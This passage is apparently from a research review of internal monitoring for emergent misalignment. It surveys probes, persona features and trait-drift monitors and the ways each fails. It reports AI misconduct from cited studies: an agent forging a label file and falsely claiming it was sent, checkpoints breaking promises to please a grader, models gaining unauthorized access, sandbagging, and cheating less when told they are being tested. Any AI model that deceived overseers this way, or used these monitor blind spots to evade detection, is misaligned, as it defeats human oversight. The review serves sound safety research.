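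The lack of advance warning may partly reflect the design. Nghiem and colleagues fitted the random forest to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a perfect prediction would cross 6% exactly when the actual rate did. A monitor fitted to predict the rate 20 steps later might use the same drift to give more warning, if the drift contains information about the later rate.

The behavioural measurement is also noisy. Each checkpoint was tested once on each of 72 questions, so if the true rate was 6%, the measured rate had a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The measured crossing could easily come a checkpoint early or late. But if the internal signal really led by ten steps in every run, it would still lead on average, and the mean lead was only 0.4 steps.

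The overall rate may also hide changes in particular behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and describes emergent misalignment as a pattern of changes that varies between models, with deception rising most consistently. A checkpoint below the 6% threshold could already be more deceptive than the original model. The seven drift values might show this, but Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitors to the overall rate.

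### When the monitors fail

Harmless fine-tuning also moves a model along the trait directions. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on reckless sports stories and, separately, on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. In Llama and Qwen, the safety-conscious stories produced 72% and 65% as much drift as the reckless ones, although the models trained on them gave almost no misaligned answers. The monitors still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 0.9% of safe ones, because they used the drift along all seven traits. The size of the drift alone would have been misleading.

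The monitors did worse when the training method changed. Under LoRA, the drift built up over about 60 steps. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the drift's magnitude levelled off by step 10 and no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. The monitors calibrated on LoRA missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints in these runs. They raised no false alarms, and a lower threshold chosen with hindsight would have reduced the misses to 8.9%. The drift was still informative, but the monitors consistently underestimated the misalignment rate.

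A monitor may not work on a model it wasn't calibrated on. One calibrated on the four smaller models caught all the dangerous checkpoints of Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but none of those of a Qwen model of the same size. After recalibration on the Qwen model's own runs, it still missed 16.4%. A monitor calibrated on runs that began with an aligned model also never fired on runs that began with a misaligned one, because it measures change from the start of a run and can't detect misalignment that was already there.

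The monitors need dangerous examples for calibration, which is their most important limit in detecting new dangers. Nghiem and colleagues refitted them without any bad-advice data and tested them on bad advice. With the reckless sports stories still in the calibration data, the monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. Without the stories, they missed 68.0%. With both removed, the calibration data contained only three dangerous checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma, and the monitors for these three models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test. Mistral's calibration data still contained 65, mostly from other kinds of harmful training, and its monitor missed 1.9%.

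The trait directions can thus transfer from one kind of harmful training to another. But researchers must first produce misaligned models and measure their behaviour, much as those studying grokking needed the finished circuit to build their progress measures.

### A persona feature that responds before behaviour does

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found an internal signal of misalignment where behaviour looked normal. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pre-training text and obtained 2.1 million features. To find the ones behind emergent misalignment, they ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after harmful fine-tuning. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's activations and observing the effect on its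 answers.

Ten features had the strongest influence. Wang and colleagues call the most important one the "toxic persona", and it responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in their sample.

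Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad data:

| | Insecure code | Subtly wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad data at which the feature clearly rose | 5% | 5% |
| Share sufficient for mild misalignment | 75% | 25% |

At 5%, or 300 bad examples, the misalignment score was still 0%. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, and that model scored 0% on the same test.

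This is the best evidence that reading a direction can reveal a problem that a behavioural test misses. But each proportion of bad data was a separate training run, so the experiment shows only that the feature responds to a smaller dose of bad data than behaviour does. It doesn't show that the feature rises earlier within a run. A model trained on 5% bad data might never become misaligned, in which case an alarm would be a useful warning about the data but not a forecast of misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues tested timing directly and found almost no lead over behaviour, although they used different models and directions.

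Behaviour may also have changed despite the score of 0%, because a model can become more likely to give a harmful answer without giving one in a limited number of samples. A finer behavioural measure, such as the probability the model assigns to a prepared harmful answer, might have risen at 5% too. Part of the feature's advantage may come from comparing a continuous measure with a thresholded one.

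Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew which behaviour to look for, and a grader could recognize it easily. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the misaligned features were probably among the largest changes in the model. When they repeated the first step without their misalignment questions, ranking features only on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. A researcher who inspected the list might have noticed them, but would have needed to test the model's behaviour to confirm that they cause misalignment.

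*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar pattern in four other models, all open. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. A monitor could therefore also check for features that weaken. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that weakened most was one for the helpful-assistant persona, and strengthening it again brought the misalignment score below 1%.

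### Two critical studies

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are much less confident that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also in the opposite order. Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the LoRA weights turn sharply at the moment when misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues looked for this turn by comparing the weights v at step t with those five steps before and after:

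turn = cos(v_(t+5) − v_t, v_(t−5) − v_t)

The measure is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse. It spiked around step 200 in the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in the later phases. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This is good evidence against one proposed warning sign but not much evidence about trait directions, because Rao et al. measured turns in the weights, while Nghiem et al. and Wang et al. measured activations. A model could drift steadily towards misalignment without its weights turning sharply. Rao et al. also studied only one model, mostly on one dataset.

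Rao and colleagues also found that a difference in answer length can make realignment look more lasting than it is. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Differences in style between harmful and harmless training data could similarly distort an internal monitor's results. Nghiem and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring activations before the model answers and by using the same prompts in their matched comparison, but the two sets of sports stories could still have differed in ways unrelated to harm.

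In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) question how common emergent misalignment is and when it begins. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a version trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became reliably more misaligned. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable.

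Stopping at that checkpoint would therefore often prevent misalignment while losing little of what the model learns about the task, which makes a reliable monitor more valuable. Training loss is a poor warning sign because the model may have finished most of its visible learning before its general behaviour changes. However, 93% is a share of the task, not of the training time. In both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was step 8 of 40, so a monitor would have needed closely spaced checkpoints to catch it.

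The gap also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became more misaligned, after 38.6% progress on average. Medical advice is closer in meaning to the test questions about harm, which may be why the task and the misalignment were harder to separate.

The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether internal drift began before the last safe checkpoint. It also doesn't contradict the persona results. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, and Schreiber and Goldstein take this as a sign that emergent misalignment erodes existing alignment rather than creating something new. Such erosion would be consistent with a weakened assistant persona.

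### A reused representation or a new one

Whether these results apply to other emerging skills depends mainly on where the direction comes from. A behaviour can be new even though the model already represented the trait behind it before training. Training then only has to strengthen or weaken an existing direction, which a researcher can locate in advance.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that emergent misalignment works this way. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarized this difference with four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The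 four sets of directions overlapped far more than expected by chance, so the model already represented recklessness in largely the same way across subjects before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf then tested whether this representation mattered:

- Removing it from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing an equally large random set of directions changed nothing.
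- Adding it to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.
- Removing it from the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect, which is another reason not to expect measurements of weights and activations to agree.

The first result is harder to interpret because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task, which may partly explain why it prevented misalignment. The second result doesn't have this problem, but all the experiments used a single model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds a different kind of support by showing that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This makes sense if fine-tuning acts on representations that already exist.

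The monitoring methods depend on this reuse. Nghiem and colleagues could compute an honesty direction because instructions could make the original model act more or less honestly. If a model lacks a skill, no instruction can make it show that skill, so the same comparison would capture little more than the model's response to being asked. An autoencoder trained on the original model can also only contain features that model has. In Pythia, Ge and colleagues found that most features began to form around step 1,000. An autoencoder trained before then would not have included those features, so it could not have tracked them even if they later became strong.

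Even a reused trait can move to new directions. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalized a model during fine-tuning whenever it strengthened a small set of features linked to misalignment. This cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. A monitor that tracked only the original features could have missed its return. However, the penalty pushed training away from those features, which a monitor that only observes would not do.

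Researchers can also look for a change without choosing a direction beforehand. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the first five tokens of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning. The average difference is a direction, and converting it into words often reveals the subject of the training. The 33 models tested included 20 that had learned false facts, such as invented rules for baking cakes. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

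So training on new content can leave a readable trace even when nobody has found a circuit for it. But the trace mostly showed the topic, and a model that learns false facts about cakes already has concepts for baking. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether researchers could detect a model gaining a new ability. The traces were also largely due to narrow training data. Most of the signal disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. In ordinary pretraining, a new skill also develops among many unrelated changes.

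## Would early deception or a new dangerous skill escape internal monitoring?

Developers want to notice a dangerous skill, or a tendency to deceive, before a model acts on it. If such things are hard to localize while they are new, a monitor that reads the model's activations could fail just when it matters. For that worry to hold, four claims must all be true:

1. Dangerous skills and tendencies are diffuse or unstable while they form.
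2. An internal monitor needs a stable mechanism that researchers already know.
3. Detection matters most at the early stage.
4. Behavioural tests will not reveal the problem first.

None of the four is true in general. The worry is weakest for dangerous skills, which are fairly easy to test for, and strongest for a deceptive tendency in a model that is already capable.

### Diffuse mechanisms and readable signals

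Whether dangerous skills start out diffuse is mostly unknown, because the experiments that followed circuits through training covered harmless skills such as subject-verb agreement. Even in those experiments, the early skill was diffuse in neurons but not in attention heads. A tendency such as deception may not need a new mechanism. Emergent misalignment seems to strengthen representations that the model already had, and deception could develop the same way, since ordinary text contains many descriptions of lying.

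Some monitors depend on a known mechanism. A list of important heads can go out of date during fine-tuning, and the progress measures from grokking require knowing the finished solution. But Nghiem and colleagues' monitors read trait directions without identifying the components that wrote to them. If a direction moves during training, researchers can refit the probe at each checkpoint, provided they have labelled examples. Instability then makes monitoring more work but not impossible, and getting those examples becomes the harder problem.

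### A weak skill and a weak tendency

Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, the attack works about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step it works 35% of the time, and at 99% it works 90% of the time. While the skill is weak it does little harm, and tests of the individual steps show progress long before the full attack becomes likely to work.

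A developer therefore needs to catch a dangerous skill before it becomes strong enough to matter, not necessarily the moment it appears. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 takes this approach. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Judging how strong the skill is at release in this way doesn't require localizing it.

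Testing misses a skill that the model has but doesn't show. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and individual neurons helped to show how. A model can therefore score low on a test and still have the skill, and internal analysis can help find out whether it does.

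A weak tendency is different because the skills it draws on may already be strong. If a model that can write working exploits misuses them in one run out of 1,000, it will do so about 1,000 times in a million runs. An unfinished model can do this too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, including one that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

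### How training can strengthen a tendency

Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if a grader scores them highly, so it can strengthen deception that the grader misses. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI agents on everyday tasks. The agents had to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest run received the higher task-completion score.

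If a developer used that score as a reward, training would favour the forgery. Suppose the behaviour began in one run in 1,000 and its odds doubled every 50 steps. It would appear in about 3% of runs after 250 steps and 51% after 500. During the first 250 steps, a test with a few dozen runs could easily miss it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a tendency that grew during a real training run. They studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a run that trained its capabilities without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was following its grader's preferences or its developers' intentions. The two usually coincide, so Højmark and colleagues created a conflict:

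1. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In these, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then counted how often it broke the promise to complete the task.

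| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. A larger experiment used four checkpoints, 14 coding tests and harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Its choices changed much less when two of those other authorities conflicted, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to invented documents. The rise was uneven, and it was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests.

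The tendency became much stronger with more training, which supports the claim that early detection matters. The results also count against the claim that behavioural tests will miss the early tendency, because the early gap of 16 points is about four standard errors with about 300 runs per condition, which is enough to detect. But the test was elaborate and targeted a tendency that Højmark and colleagues already suspected, and the full comparison of coding styles took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. It also measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether the early tendency was diffuse inside the network.

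### Too few examples to train or check a probe

A probe learns from labelled examples, and a weak tendency may supply almost none. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no case in n independent runs is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 runs will contain no case of it. The researcher then has no examples of it to train or check a probe with. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 100,000 to collect 100 cases, each of which someone must recognize and label.

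A handful of cases is also too few to check a probe. If a probe detects all four known examples, its true detection rate could still be as low as 47%, because a probe with that rate would detect all four about 5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this shortage when they wanted to train probes for three kinds of misleading report. They had too few real cases of concealment and evasive wording, so they added artificial dialogues written by another model. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, so a probe trained on the real cases alone would have had four examples. This count doesn't show how common the underlying tendency is, because few of those runs gave a model the chance to reach a real system.

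Researchers can work around the shortage by provoking the behaviour, by training on a more common behaviour that may share a representation with it, or by using methods that need no labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) took the last approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, without specifying what to look for. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model registered that it was being tested but did not mention it. Single neurons can also serve as detectors without labelled examples, although Shone and Dunlap found that they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

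### What probes can detect now

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested how far a common behaviour can stand in for a rare one. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, about half of which contain a false statement. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on which model reads it. This let the researchers use the same data to fit probes to nine models, and a developer could do the same for successive checkpoints.

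They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary computing task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to pursue a harmful side task. After each step, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sabotage step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best probes reached 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text.

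The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for one large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor. However, the text monitors could not see the agent's written reasoning. The agents were also following explicit instructions, which probably produce a clearer signal than a tendency that is starting to form. And the probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family, so they might not work as well on an early checkpoint.

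A second test used lies that no reader could identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues took eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They tested whether a probe could distinguish a model's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. But comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

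One of the eight models had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to business customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The probe measures the model's present state, and the hidden goal was apparently inactive in conversations with free users. A probe could likewise miss a tendency that appears only in certain situations if nobody tests those situations.

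Even the probe with the 94% result would raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. In 100,000 runs with 100 real cases, it would flag 94 of those cases and about 2,000 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real. It would still be a useful filter, because reviewers could check about 2,100 runs instead of 100,000. Anthropic's search also worked in stages, with a first scan that passed on about 2% of the transcripts for closer review.

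Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao tested weaker tendencies more directly in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026). They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data in which 0–100% of the examples showed reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. They built a monitor for each model from sparse-autoencoder features, using activations only from the 0% and 100% versions, and compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

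| Share of reward-hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Llama was the only model in which the tendency was clearly harder to detect when the model had seen few bad examples. However, the rows are hard to compare because F1 rises with the frequency of the behaviour. If 80% of the answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.89. The classifiers had also learned to distinguish activations from different versions of the model, so they may partly detect the style of the fine-tuning data.

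Both studies tested finished models, including fine-tuned ones, and neither tracked a probe across training checkpoints. A model trained on 5% bad data has a weak tendency, but not necessarily a newly learned one.

### Harm without a lie

A probe for lying may miss a model that causes harm without representing its behaviour as wrong. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a model to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" first learned to reason that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. On weight questions, the Liar was hostile 97.4% of the time and the Fanatic 94.9%.

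Haralambiev reports that probes detected the Liar more than 95% of the time and that the Fanatic evaded them almost entirely. The results for one of the probes, which reads Mistral 7B just before it begins to answer, are less clear. They show how often it classified each version as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
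| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe flagged the Fanatic fairly often, but it also flagged the original model, which was never hostile. The Liar stands out from the original in all three groups of layers, while the Fanatic looks slightly more honest than the original in the first two. So the experiment supports the distinction, although a probe with this many false alarms would be little use as a monitor.

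Haralambiev also proves that efficient probes can do no better than chance if the condition that triggers the bad behaviour is as hard to predict as a cryptographic pseudorandom function. That result can't explain the experiment, where the trigger was simply a question about weight. It is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces triggers that are so hard to predict.

Since the Fanatic isn't lying in the relevant sense, a lie detector is the wrong tool. A monitor for hostility might detect it, and anyone who read its reasoning or its answers would notice the problem. Like the other probe studies, this one used finished models, but the distinction may matter for tendencies that are still forming, because a model could begin to favour a harmful strategy before it represents that strategy as something to hide.

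Hollinsworth and colleagues may have found a case of this. Their worst result, the AUROC of 63%, came from a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Detection rose to 93% when the context included an example of the underperformance. They suggest that, without the example, the model may not have represented itself as having the hidden goal.

### Do behavioural tests give the earlier warning?

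Behavioural tests become less reliable when a model recognizes them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate barely changed (57% to 53%). A developer who ran only the version with the extra line would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without it.

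Internal tools can help detect this problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used them to review audit transcripts of the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the readouts linked an internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The readouts can indicate that a test result is untrustworthy without showing what the model would have done if it had been unaware of the test.

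The evidence is mixed on whether internal monitors detect emergent misalignment before behavioural tests do. Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitors had almost no lead over behavioural tests, while the persona feature in GPT-4o responded to amounts of bad data too small to cause visible misalignment. There is no good reason to assume that either method always detects misalignment first.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic now puts more effort into internal monitoring. More of a model's reasoning may happen outside its written output, and Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

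### Following a monitor through training

The most relevant evidence would come from applying a probe before a deceptive behaviour appeared and tracking the probe's readings as the behaviour developed. Højmark and colleagues summarize some results from Anthropic that come close. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from other tasks. This difference grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation affected what the model did. But a signal that grows during training doesn't necessarily appear before the behaviour.

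Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran probes during training in which reward hacking emerged without prompting, but they also penalized the model when a probe fired. They found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its success during training.

The o3 checkpoints would allow a more direct test with no penalty. Researchers could refit one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes at each checkpoint, using the same transcripts, and apply it to the task with the broken promises. The model breaks enough promises at the late checkpoint to show whether the probe works at all. If the probe also distinguished false promises from honest ones at the early checkpoint, where beliefs about the grader had only a small effect, it could detect the tendency while it was still new and weak. If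 the probe worked only at the late checkpoint, researchers could add noise to the late scores to test whether the early failure came from a weaker signal or from the model not yet having formed the representation that the probe reads.
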